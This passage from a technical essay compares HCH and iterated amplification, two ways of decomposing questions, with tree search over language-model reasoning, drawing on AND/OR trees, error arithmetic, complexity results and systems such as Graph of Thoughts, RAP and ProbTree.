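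Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ can probably match the abilities of the underlying algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably can't. Neither can exceed them. He also saw a tension between capability and safety. If Hugh is very guarded about which outputs he trusts, the system is more likely to reflect his interests, but it can do less. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

### One level per round of training

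Iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano and colleagues propose for tasks beyond human scale, applies this idea one level at a time. H is a human expert and X is the model in training. They write Amplify^H(X) for the combined system of H and several copies of X, which answers a question Q as follows:

1. H writes a subquestion, Q₁, and X answers it with A₁.
2. H reads A₁ and writes the next subquestion, and this continues until X has answered k of them.
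3. H uses the replies to write an answer, A, to the original question.

X then learns to produce A directly from Q, a step called distillation. To save human time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. H′ and X then generate the training examples together.

Each round splits the question only once, because X answers the subquestions directly, but many rounds can add up to a deep tree. If distillation is perfect and X starts out giving Hugh's unaided answers, which is HCH with one level, then X matches HCH with two levels after one round and ten levels after nine. If Hugh asks ten subquestions each time, a training example takes ten calls to X and one session with Hugh, compared with more than a billion sessions for the full ten-level tree.

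In practice, distillation loses some of the improvement. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano has endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares a round of amplification and distillation to two steps forward and one step back. The new model is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the group it learned from. The training questions also have to include the kinds of subquestions H will ask. A model trained only on divisibility by 30 might be useless when H asked about remainders.

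Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the hierarchy, and that the finished model, X, may learn to treat a problem as a whole. They consider this important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient. So even if a model trained on answers produced by splitting up questions performed well, it would not necessarily be splitting them up itself.

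### The factored cognition hypothesis

All these versions depend on whether people can break hard questions into small enough pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces this issue by imagining that you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. That is probably too little time to learn what you need, but you can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, so together they add 25 hours of work. If each of them has 100 copies too, the next level adds another 2,500 hours. Ought asks which abilities this process could reach and which it could not, however many levels were added.

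As Goldhaber and Evans state it in *solving math problems by relay*, the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by "recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks", each easier than the original. They call this a loose formulation. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing about the wider task. For example, someone could solve a self-contained part of a physics problem without having seen the whole problem or even knowing that it is about physics.

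Goldhaber and Evans had programmers take ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles, and one participant recalled some subtasks that met this standard and some that didn't. Writing a fast test for prime numbers was self-contained, because the programmer didn't need to understand the puzzle. Finding a bug often wasn't, because it required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

The pieces have to be small because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

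The hypothesis is about capability, and a group of copies could be capable without being safe. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting every view three times. Each group is trying to help, but the result is useless to the operator.

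Iterated amplification makes the more modest assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues stress that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. But that gain only guarantees progress in one round. To reach tasks far beyond a person's unaided ability, the copies have to keep finding useful ways to divide the work as the questions get harder.

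### Can people split hard problems?

In the comments on Christiano's text, cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels and with ten questions and one day of thinking per person, which is about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

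cousin_it objected that one day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. Nobody replied. The difficulty is that each copy starts with no calculus, however much the other copies have learned. A copy that receives an answer about curved spacetime has to learn enough to use it before the day ends.

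One possible solution is for the copies to work like clerks, following written instructions and updating a shared library without understanding the theory they are building. This might make strong HCH much more capable. But the main reason to put Hugh at every node was to apply his judgement throughout, and his judgement is less useful when he doesn't understand what he is working on.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that ordinary working life provides strong evidence against HCH. He thinks people are bad at finding new ways to divide a problem so that the pieces fit together afterwards, and that anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. For example, he describes a product designer who knows what a program should do and an engineer who knows how to write it. In his experience, a designer who can also write code does far better than the two of them together.

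Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful, because organisations often outperform individuals. They expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees, because copies have no office politics or conflicting interests, and can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. Wentworth replies that most people in bureaucracies are already trying to help, and that the main obstacle is information. If Hugh can't tell an expert from a convincing fraud in some field, he probably can't tell which of his copies can either, and adding copies doesn't solve the problem.

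Wentworth does accept one advantage of copies. Because the same model fills every role, developers could put a lot of effort into a single procedure for working together, and every copy would know it. He thinks if HCH is going to rely on such a procedure, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people.

The designer and the engineer in a company know different things, while copies of Hugh share the same knowledge and aims, so HCH would avoid some of their misunderstandings. But successful companies are still weak evidence for HCH, because people who solve problems together usually all know the overall task, as Goldhaber and Evans point out. They can ask what a request is for and notice when it is the wrong request. A copy in weak HCH can do neither unless the person above has included the relevant background.

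Christiano and colleagues give an example of how much background a piece may need. A person compares two designs for a public transit system by asking separately about usefulness and cost. The question about usefulness leads to a forecast of how many people will travel, and the question about cost leads to an estimate of maintenance, which depends partly on that forecast. In weak HCH, the copy estimating maintenance can't see the forecast, so someone higher up has to notice the connection, get the forecast first and include it in the question about maintenance. Hugh can do that for two pieces of a familiar kind of project, but with an unfamiliar problem he may not know which pieces depend on each other until he has solved much of it.

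## Alternatives and parts: how the two trees differ

AI researchers separated these two kinds of tree long before language models existed. *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 1970) has separate headings for the "State-Space Approach" and the "Problem-Reduction Approach". A state-space program moves step by step from a starting position to a goal, as Tree of Thoughts does. A problem-reduction program replaces a problem with smaller problems, as Hugh does when he turns a conjecture into lemmas.

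An AND/OR tree can represent both alternatives and parts. Alternatives are the branches of an OR node, which is solved once any one of them is solved, and parts are the branches of an AND node, which is solved once all of them are. The University of Texas at Austin's *Solution to an AND/OR Graph* applies these rules from the bottom of the tree upwards. Diagrams usually mark an AND node with an arc across its branches.

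The solutions have different shapes too. If a tree has only OR nodes, a single path from top to bottom is a complete solution. If it has AND nodes, the solution must include every branch below them, which makes it a tree. In their lecture slides on search, Stein, Lettmann and Hagen (2021) call solution trees a generalisation of solution paths and require every subproblem in a solution to be solved.

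### The two recursions

Each method has a rule that relates a node to the nodes below it. In search, V(s) is the value of a state s, and a is a possible next step:

- **Search:** V(s) is the evaluator's score if s is a finished solution. Otherwise, V(s) is the largest V(s + a) among the possible next steps.
- **Decomposition:** A(Q) is a direct answer if the question Q is small enough. Otherwise, A(Q) = combine(Q, A(q₁), …, A(qₖ)), where q₁ to qₖ are the subquestions.

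The search rule is idealized, since a real program tries only a few next steps and often has to estimate their values. After finding the largest value, the program can discard the others. In decomposition, "combine" stands for whatever Hugh does with the replies, and he may need all of them.

AND/OR trees bring the two rules together. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, give the standard version, in which V* is the lowest possible cost of solving a state, c is the cost of an action, and the sum runs over all the states that the action leads to:

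V*(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ V*(s′)]

Suppose a traveller can reach a conference by train for £120 or by plane. Flying involves a £10 booking fee and three parts: getting to the airport (£40 by taxi or £15 by bus), the flight (£60), and the metro into town (£5). With the cheaper bus, flying costs £10 + £15 + £60 + £5 = £90, which is less than the train. We take the minimum over alternatives because the traveller needs only one of them. We add up the parts because the traveller needs all of them, so the cheap bus is no use if the plane is full.

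If every action leads to just one state, the sum has a single term and the formula describes an ordinary shortest-path search. It describes pure decomposition when every state has only one possible action, since there is nothing to choose. HCH fits the formula only loosely, because Hugh combines answers by judgement rather than addition. The formula also assumes that the parts are independent, which isn't true of many real questions.

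### Solving 4, 9, 10 and 13 in parts

Tree of Thoughts solves the Game of 24 by trying one equation after another. Hugh could instead start from the target. He notices that 24 = 4 × 6 and asks two copies of himself for help:

1. One copy receives the question "Make 4 from 9 and 13" and answers 13 − 9.
2. Another copy receives "Make 6 from 4 and 10" and answers 10 − 4.
3. Hugh multiplies the two results and gets (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

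This is the same expression that the search found, but neither copy was given the target of 24. In the search, every call had to work on the whole remaining puzzle.

The order of steps also matters less in a decomposition than in a search. A search treats the two orders of subtraction as separate paths, even though both leave 4 and 6. Sharon lists reliable detection of such duplicates as an open problem for tree search over language. In the decomposition, the two subtractions are parts with no order between them. For a question with ten independent parts, a search would have 3,628,800 possible orders for the same work.

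Hugh does have to divide the numbers between the copies, giving each its own pair, so that the parts are independent. If he just asked for "a 4" and "a 6" from the full list, one copy could return the 4 itself and the other could return 10 − 4. Both answers would be correct, but together they would use the 4 twice and leave out 9 and 13.

He could also have chosen a bad split. For example, since 24 = 3 × 8, he might have asked one copy to make 3 from two of the numbers and another to make 8 from the other two. The table shows what each pair can make, leaving out negative differences.

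| Pair | Sum | Difference | Product | Quotients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 and 9 | 13 | 5 | 36 | 0.44, 2.25 |
| 10 and 13 | 23 | 3 | 130 | 0.77, 1.3 |
| 4 and 10 | 14 | 6 | 40 | 0.4, 2.5 |
| 9 and 13 | 22 | 4 | 117 | 0.69, 1.44 |
| 4 and 13 | 17 | 9 | 52 | 0.31, 3.25 |
| 9 and 10 | 19 | 1 | 90 | 0.9, 1.11 |

The numbers 10 and 13 make 3, but no pair makes 8. Using one number for one factor and three for the other doesn't work either, because neither 3 nor 8 is on the list. So 3 × 8 fails however Hugh distributes the numbers and however skilled the copies are.

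Choosing a split therefore means choosing among alternatives. The full tree for this puzzle has an OR node at the top, with a branch for each split. Each branch leads to an AND node with two subquestions. Each subquestion is another OR node, because a copy that has to make 6 from 4 and 10 can add, subtract, multiply or divide. If Hugh picks 3 × 8 and a copy reports that 8 is impossible, he can go back and try 4 × 6, as a search program would.

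Classical AI has algorithms for this kind of choice. One of them, AO*, estimates the cost of solving each unsolved state. As Upadhya and Cohen describe it, the program follows the split with the lowest estimated cost, expands an unsolved part of it, and updates the estimates for the states above it, which may lead it to switch to another split. It finishes only when every part of its chosen solution is complete, and that solution is optimal as long as the estimates never exceed the true costs. Hugh has no guide this reliable when he splits up a question about economic policy.

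Even in this small puzzle, finding the split takes most of the insight. To see that 9 and 13 should make the 4 while 4 and 10 make the 6, Hugh practically has to solve both subquestions himself. He could also get the same factors by keeping the 4 and asking the copy to make 6 from the other three numbers (9 + 10 − 13 = 6). That split leaves more work for the copy, but Hugh has less reason to expect it to succeed.

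### Five points of comparison

| | Tree search over reasoning steps | HCH-style decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| **What a branch is** | A different next step towards the same answer | A different question that contributes to the answer |
| **What a node sees** | The whole remaining problem, usually with the steps on its path | One subquestion, with any background the parent includes |
| **What travels upwards** | A score, or nothing until a path succeeds | The content of an answer |
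| **Where the result comes from** | The program picks one finished path | The parent writes an answer using the replies |
| **Whether it needs an evaluator** | Yes, to choose between paths | Not to rank branches, but the parent has to judge the replies |

Search systems differ in what a node contains. Wei and colleagues distinguish nodes that hold the full partial solution from nodes that hold a state and a single action. The second kind lets the evaluator focus on whether one step is good. That step is still part of an attempt at the original problem, whereas copy Ac in the lemma example could do its job without being given the original problem.

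Monte Carlo tree search passes scores up the tree and uses them to choose where to search next, but the scores don't become part of the answer. If one branch of a geometry problem has a success rate of 57%, that figure never appears in the proof. In HCH, by contrast, Hugh builds the larger proof out of the proofs of his lemmas.

The last row is the least clear-cut. Hugh has to decide whether to trust each reply, and he may want to ask again if one looks wrong, but he doesn't have to say which of two replies is better, since they answer different questions. Decomposition therefore still requires evaluation, spread over many smaller judgements.

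Classifying methods by how their calls are arranged can miss these differences. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into sequential, parallel and tree-shaped structures. Its tree structure ends with one path to the answer, so it corresponds to search. But its parallel group contains both self-consistency, which votes among attempts at one question, and Branch-Solve-Merge, which splits a task into subproblems and merges the partial solutions. Both methods run calls side by side, but the branches are alternatives in self-consistency and parts in Branch-Solve-Merge.

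### How errors compound

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. A search with ten attempts fails only if all ten are wrong. The probability of that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the search succeeds about 97% of the time.

Suppose Hugh needs correct answers to ten subquestions, and each copy is right 90% of the time. The probability that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each copy is right 99% of the time, that probability rises to about 90%. Each extra required part therefore makes the decomposition less reliable, whereas adding branches to the search makes it more reliable.

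Splitting the question can still be worthwhile. Splitting it into ten parts works better than a single attempt that is right 30% of the time, as long as each part is answered correctly more than about 89% of the time and Hugh combines the answers correctly. Whether the parts are that much easier depends on the question.

In *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) express the same contrast in terms of error. When a program generates several pieces of code and tests can identify a correct one, the error of the result is the smallest error among those pieces. When a program splits a text to count something in it, the errors of the separate counts can add up. They also warn that splitting a task more finely can increase the total error, even though each call has less to do.

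Deeper trees need more reliable people. In the tree of 13 people with three questions each, if each person is right 99% of the time, everyone is right 88% of the time. In the tree of 1,111,111,111 people, a 90% chance that nobody makes a mistake would require each person to have an error rate of about one in ten billion. No person is that reliable, so a large HCH tree has to tolerate mistakes.

Hugh can guard against wrong replies by putting each subquestion to several copies and taking the majority answer. If he can recognise correct answers, he can instead ask again whenever a reply is wrong. The table assumes ten subquestions, 90% accuracy for each reply, and independent errors.

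| Method | Each part correct | All ten correct | Replies used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reply | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |
| Perfect check, up to two tries | 99% | 90% | 10–20 |
| Perfect check, up to three tries | 99.9% | 99% | 10–30 |

Checking takes much less compute than voting, but the checks have to be reliable. Each checked part is a small search, with alternative attempts and an evaluator. If the evaluator is imperfect, like the one described earlier, extra attempts would stop helping at some point.

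The assumption that errors are independent also favours voting. If half of a copy's 10% error rate comes from misconceptions that all copies share, voting can't raise accuracy on each part above 95%, and all ten parts will be right at most 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that voting relies on correct answers being common, so it fails when a popular line of reasoning is wrong. In ideal HCH, voting may not help at all, because if Hugh always responds the same way to the same situation, a thousand copies given the same question will give the same answer. To get different answers, he would have to vary the question or ask for a different method.

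Shared errors also weaken the search result. Suppose the model's 30% success rate means that it always gets three questions in ten right and the other seven wrong. Ten attempts at each question will then do no better than one. But shared errors help a decomposition without redundancy. If all ten copies tend to be right or wrong together, all ten parts are right at once more often, up to 90% of the time. So dependence between calls can bring the two figures, 97% and 35%, closer together or even reverse their order.

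Some mistakes also do little damage. If one part of a transit plan overestimates maintenance costs by 2%, the comparison between two designs probably won't change. A missing lemma in a proof is more serious, but the person who asked for the lemma can read the proof and may notice the gap. Hugh can also ask for the same quantity to be worked out in two ways and investigate when the results disagree. These methods work best when errors are visible, because a false reply that looks convincing will pass both a careless check and a vote among copies that find it convincing.

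HCH is meant for questions whose final answers nobody can check directly, so most of the checking has to be done on the parts. Checking only the final answer would be simpler. If Hugh could do that perfectly, he could repeat the whole ten-part process ten times and have about a 99% chance of at least one success, even with the original 35% chance of success per run.

### What the ideal versions could compute

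Computational complexity theory provides a more abstract way to compare the two trees. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which yes-or-no questions the judge could answer with help from an ideally trained AI system.

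If the AI system can offer a single piece of evidence for the judge to check, the problems the judge can settle are those in the class NP. For example, it may be hard to find a route through 500 towns that is shorter than 2,000 kilometres, but it's easy to add up the distances on a proposed route. Tree search over reasoning steps is a problem of this kind when a correct path is short and a program can check it quickly. The search has to determine whether at least one path passes the check.

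A larger class, PSPACE, contains every question that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues reach it with debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of the judge. One question in this class is whether a player can force a win in a turn-limited game. The player needs one good move on each of their own turns, so those turns are OR nodes. The move must lead to a win against every possible reply, so the opponent's turns are AND nodes. In most such games, no short list of moves proves that the player can always win, because the list would cover only one way for the opponent to play.

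Irving and colleagues then point out that PSPACE can also be defined as recursion of polynomial depth, and that iterated amplification matches this definition. Their example of a PSPACE problem is counting primes. Hugh could count the primes below 16 by asking one copy to count those from 0 to 7 and another to count those from 8 to 15, then adding their answers, 4 and 2, to get 6. Each copy can halve its range again until only one number is left to test. With 100 halvings the tree covers 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, yet nobody in it does more than add two numbers or test one for primality. Every branch contributes to the total, so there is no single best path for a search to return.

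*Weak HCH accesses EXP* goes a step further. EXP contains the questions that an algorithm can settle in exponential time, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows how Hugh could answer them by simulating a computer. The computer is a Turing machine, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The simulation works backwards:

1. Hugh asks what state the machine is in after its last possible step.
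2. To answer a question about step i, a copy asks for the machine's state and the nearby symbols at step i − 1, and works out what happens next.
3. If a copy needs a symbol further along the tape, it works out how the machine moved and asks where that symbol was one step earlier.
4. At step 0, a copy knows the starting position and answers directly.

The machine may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but each step's number has at most 31 digits, so every question stays short. The step number gets smaller at each level, so the recursion ends. This construction goes beyond the result of Irving and colleagues because it allows exponentially many levels. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* also lists strong HCH under R, the class of questions that an algorithm can settle in finite time. Pointers make this possible by letting people work with documents of unlimited size.

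NP is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXP. Most complexity theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved either step. A search program can still solve a PSPACE problem given enough time, just as ordinary computers can count primes or play out every line of a small game. The classes describe what a limited judge can reliably settle with different kinds of help.

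These results don't come close to showing that HCH would work. Irving and colleagues stress that their complexity arguments are "analogies only", and they don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. The proofs assume an ideal model and a human who follows an algorithm without mistakes. In the Turing machine construction, a single wrong symbol can make everything that depends on it wrong. Since iterated amplification adds about one level per round of training, reaching 2¹⁰⁰ levels would take an impossible number of rounds, though 100 levels might be feasible.

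The judge is also a poor model of a person. A person can solve small versions of problems that become intractable when large, but can't add a trillion numbers, which is easy by the standards of complexity theory. More importantly, the proofs supply the decomposition in advance. Halving a range of numbers and stepping back through a computation are mechanical procedures, while Hugh would have to invent a way to split a question about a security plan.

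### Running a search inside HCH

HCH can carry out a tree search if Hugh asks about alternatives instead of parts. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, he could write down several possible first equations. He would then ask one copy to make 24 from 4, 4 and 10, another from 10, 13 and 13, and so on. Each copy would do the same with its own numbers. Hugh would check the replies with a calculator and return any expression that equals 24. In this recursion, he combines answers by returning the best one.

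Hugh can also run more sophisticated searches. He can ask a copy whether a partial solution looks promising before he asks more questions about it. He can also keep the visit counts for Monte Carlo tree search, because he can choose each question after reading the last reply. In weak HCH, the copies further down would need the relevant counts in their questions, since they have no shared memory. A search inside HCH needs a good evaluator, like any other search.

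Hugh can also search over ways to decompose a question. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, compares HCH with a version that has a "decomposition oracle", which tells each copy the right way to split its question. That version would resemble ideal debate, where the debaters can supply the explanation. In ordinary HCH, the copies have to find the splits themselves. Shah notes that they could in principle try every possible decomposition, and he doesn't think researchers should rule out this brute-force approach.

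Shah's reason is the size of the tree. With two questions per person and 100 levels, it has about 10³⁰ people, and iterated amplification with perfect distillation could approximate its result in 99 rounds. He expects real distillation to take longer, perhaps by a factor of 100, but considers that manageable. In a tree that large, he doesn't expect the reasoning to look like anything an individual person does.

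How deep brute force could go depends on how many splits each person tries. With ten splits of two parts each, 10³⁰ people are enough for about 23 levels. With a thousand splits, they are enough for only about nine. The copies also can't try a split that relies on a concept none of them can think of. People often learn how to divide up a problem by working on it for months, but each copy in HCH starts afresh. Hugh would also have to recognise which split had produced a good answer. He can do this in the Game of 24, where the 3 × 8 split visibly fails, but a bad way of dividing up an economic policy may still produce a complete and plausible report.

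HCH can carry out a tree search, but an ordinary tree search can't generally carry out HCH. The search program compares the branches below a node and keeps one or more of them, but it never combines their contents into an answer. If it had a proof of lemma A on one branch and a proof of lemma B on another, it could return either proof, but neither alone would prove the conjecture.

A single path could contain an entire decomposition. The model could state lemma A, prove it, do the same for B and C, and then combine them. For a small problem, that may be the best approach. But the path has to include the work on every part, so its length grows with the total number of questions in the tree, not the number of levels. The tree with ten subquestions per question and ten levels would become a path with more than a billion questions and answers, and each new call would have to receive everything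 written so far. Irving and colleagues make the related observation that arguments are usually long because they cover many branches.

A programmer could shorten the path by deleting the work on each finished lemma and keeping only the result. The program could also start each lemma with a fresh prompt that left out the rest of the problem. But the program would then be solving separate subquestions and combining the replies, so the programmer would have added parts nodes to the search.

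## Systems that combine search and decomposition

In many published systems, some nodes branch into alternatives and others into parts. A system's name is an unreliable guide to which method it uses, since one method with "tree-of-thought" in its title splits questions, and some recursive programs carry out a search. To classify a system, it helps to look at what each call receives and what the program does with the reply.

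### Graph of Thoughts

*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to combine the results of two branches, which Tree of Thoughts lacks. In its best-known result, GPT-3.5 sorted lists of 128 digits with a median error 62% lower than with Tree of Thoughts, at more than 31% lower cost.

For a list of 32 digits, the program follows this plan:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the list into two lists of 16.
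2. It sorts each short list five times, and the program keeps the best attempt at each.
3. It merges the two sorted lists ten times, and the program keeps the best result.
4. It tries to repair the merged list ten times, and the program again keeps the best result.

The two short lists are parts of the task, while the repeated attempts at each job are alternatives. Each sorting call receives only the 16 digits in its half. The user, rather than the model, decides how to divide the task and writes the plan before the program starts.

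The program scores an attempt by counting the pairs of neighbouring digits in the wrong order, then adding the number of missing or surplus copies of each digit. Only a correctly sorted list scores zero errors, so the program has a perfect evaluator. In Besta and colleagues' printed example, one of the five attempts at each half was correct. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, a single attempt at each half would get both right 4% of the time. Five attempts at each would raise that to 45%.

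Search therefore contributes to the result. But Tree of Thoughts also makes and scores many attempts, and the experiment gave the methods similar budgets. Tree of Thoughts lacked the splitting and merging, to which Besta and colleagues attribute their method's advantage. That advantage grew with the length of the list. Their method's median error was almost the same as that of a cheaper version of Tree of Thoughts for 32 digits, 61% lower for 64 and 69% lower for 128. The headline result is mainly evidence for decomposition rather than tree search.

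Besta and colleagues say that merging is usually easier than solving a large problem from scratch. But merging can still be the hardest step in the plan. In their example, all ten merges contained mistakes, and only one of the ten repairs produced a correct list.

They also propose a measure called volume, the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced a given thought. Volume quantifies the difference between a solution path and a solution tree. In a two-way tree with about 1,000 thoughts, a thought at the bottom can draw on only the nine or so above it. If the program merges the branches again, the final thought can draw on nearly all the thoughts in the tree.

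### Tree of Problems

*Tree of Problems* (Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden, 2024) removes the search, so it doesn't score anything or choose between attempts. The program splits a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, and the model solves the smallest ones and merges the solutions level by level. Each solving call sees only its own small problem, and each merging call sees the problems directly below it and their solutions. The researchers set the number of branches and levels.

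They reran three tasks from *Graph of Thoughts* with a version of GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best results they obtained for the two older tree and graph methods.

| Task | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts | Graph of Thoughts | Tree of Problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting 32 digits | 2 | 17 | 28 | 68 |
| Finding common elements of two sets | 7 | 25 | 46 | 65 |
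| Counting countries named in a text | 0 | 0 | 26 | 31 |

For sorting, Tree of Problems splits the input into four lists of eight digits. This takes four sorting calls and three merging calls, not counting the split, compared with 31 replies in the printed Graph of Thoughts example. Shorter lists may explain much of the improvement, since the experiment changed both the size of the pieces and the amount of scoring. The result still shows that decomposition can work well on these tasks without search.

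The method suits only problems that divide into smaller versions of themselves, and even then it doesn't always help. On a word-sorting task, it scored 83.1%, compared with 61.9% for a chain of thought, but the model scored 83.7% when it answered directly. On three other tasks, the method did worse than a chain of thought by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Zebaze and colleagues attribute these losses to inconsistency, since a model can fail on one problem after solving a closely related one.

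A variant handles problems whose parts must be solved in order. Suppose a coin starts heads up and eight people each either flip it or leave it alone. One call works out the coin's position after four people. The program then writes a new question that starts from that position and covers the other four. The second call doesn't need information about the first four people or the original question. GPT-3.5 answered 99.8% of these eight-person questions correctly this way, compared with 84.0% using a chain of thought. With sixteen people, the scores were 75.6% and 71.8%.

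### Subquestions on a search path

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a form of Monte Carlo tree search. For school mathematics problems, each search step is a subquestion. The same model proposes the subquestions, answers them and helps score them.

In the water-slide problem, the model might propose two alternative first subquestions, how long each of Amy's trips takes or how often she could climb in the 15 minutes before the slide closes if she never came down. Only the trip length is useful. If the search follows that branch, the model answers 5 minutes and can then ask how many trips fit into 15 minutes. These two subquestions are parts of the solution, since it needs both, but they lie on a single path. The tree branches only where the model considers a different next subquestion.

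Each call includes the original problem and the values found so far, so the model can use the 5 minutes without anyone deciding that the next call needs them. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests how well models plan disaster responses with software tools, applies RAP in the same way. It prompts the model for each new subquestion "based on the user question and previous answers". A copy in weak HCH would not have the original question or the previous answers unless its parent included them.

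RAP scores a subquestion by combining the model's estimate of how useful it is, r₁, with the share of sampled answers that agree, r₂. The reward is r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α), where α sets their relative weight. A subquestion that the model consistently gets wrong can still score well, because the sampled answers can agree on the same wrong answer.

Hao and colleagues tested RAP on GSM8K with Meta's LLaMA-33B. They also tested least-to-most prompting, in which the model writes all the subquestions first, then answers them in order without searching.

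| Method | Correct |
|---|---:|
| Chain of thought | 29.4% |
| Chain of thought, vote among 10 samples | 46.8% |
| Least-to-most prompting | 25.5% |
| Least-to-most prompting, vote among 10 samples | 42.5% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 48.6% |
| RAP, 10 iterations, combining their answers | 51.6% |

Subquestions without search did slightly worse than an ordinary chain of thought, so RAP's improvement probably came from searching, or from choosing each subquestion after reading the previous answer. Its lead over a simple vote is modest, and one RAP iteration can take many more model calls than one chain.

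RAP's most impressive result is on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, where each step is a move rather than a subquestion. Using RAP with 20 iterations, LLaMA-33B solved 64% of the problems, while GPT-4 with a chain of thought solved about 48%. Wei and colleagues classify RAP as search in their 2026 survey, which fits whether the steps are moves or subquestions.

*VReST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to mathematics questions about images. Each node contains a subquestion and its answer, and every call receives the image, the original question and all the earlier steps on its path. The model estimates the probabilities that the subquestions are useful (R₁) and that the latest answer is correct (R₂), and the program uses √(R₁R₂) as the score.

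VReST, using a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 64.5% of questions correctly on the MathVista benchmark. A chain of thought scored 54.6%, and a vote among several chains scored 62.3%. The search's advantage over voting was larger on the harder MathVision benchmark, where search scored 26.6% and voting scored 21.7%. The subquestions are again steps on a path, so these figures don't measure how well isolated copies would have answered them.

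*DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses search to teach a model when to look things up. For each subquestion, the program has the model answer once from memory and once after retrieving documents, so three subquestions could produce eight paths. Each call receives the original question and all the earlier subquestions and answers on its path.

The program explores the paths with the fewest retrievals first and stops when one reaches the correct final answer. This search requires the correct answer in advance, so it is used only to create training examples. The trained model then writes a single sequence of subquestions and chooses when to retrieve documents. The version built on Llama-3-8B averaged 47.7 points across five sets of questions, compared with 42.1 for the strongest existing method in the test, a chain of thought with retrieved documents. The search chooses how to answer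 each subquestion the model generates, but it never compares different ways of splitting the question at a given step.

### A tree of subquestions

*Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ProbTree, a method much closer to HCH than the paper's title suggests. One of its example questions is when the religious order that founded Harvard College arrived in the region served by the Rainbow Times. A GPT-3 model first writes a complete tree of subquestions, including which order founded the college and which region the Rainbow Times serves. Another is when "#1" arrived in "#2", and the program replaces these placeholders with the answers to those two subquestions.

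The call that looks for the date therefore receives a question about when the Puritans arrived in New England, and nothing about Harvard or the Rainbow Times. Each subquestion is a part of its parent question. The program works up from the bottom of the tree and gives each parent its children's questions and answers.

The model also writes alternative answers to the question at every node, one from memory and one with retrieved documents. If the question has subquestions, the model writes a third answer based on the subquestions' answers. The program keeps the answer with the highest confidence score, which it calculates from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its explanation.

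For an answer built from subquestions, the program averages the log-probability scores for the split, each child's answer and the parent's explanation. This can make a large tree look too reliable. If every score corresponded to 90%, the average would too, but the chance that ten independent answers are all correct would be only 35%.

The table shows how changing parts of the method affected the scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure the overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer.

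| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full ProbTree | 64.1 | 41.5 | 71.8 |
| Subquestions in sequence, with the last answer as the result | 51.7 | 39.0 | 69.2 |
| No answers built from subquestions | 63.9 | 34.8 | 65.1 |
| Random choice among the candidate answers | 53.2 | 25.0 | 52.0 |

ProbTree decomposes a question and runs a small search at each node, and its results depend heavily on that search. Combining replies helped on two of the three benchmarks, but choosing well among the candidate answers mattered more on all three.

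One example shows why it helps the parent to see its own question again. The system had to name a Canadian rock band that released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in the Modern Drummer Hall of Fame. The sequential version found the band, Rush, then asked about its drummer and returned "Neil Peart" as the final answer. In the tree version, the parent received the same two replies along with the original question, and answered "Rush". Cao and colleagues present this as recovering from a bad decomposition of the question.

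ProbTree still differs from HCH in how it chooses subquestions. It plans the entire tree in one call, before it has any answers. In HCH, Hugh can read one reply before deciding what to ask next, and each copy of him can split its own question.

### Formal theorem proving

Formal theorem proving clearly separates alternatives from parts. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks proofs and tracks the statements still to be proved, called goals. A tactic is a command that either proves a goal or replaces it with new subgoals.

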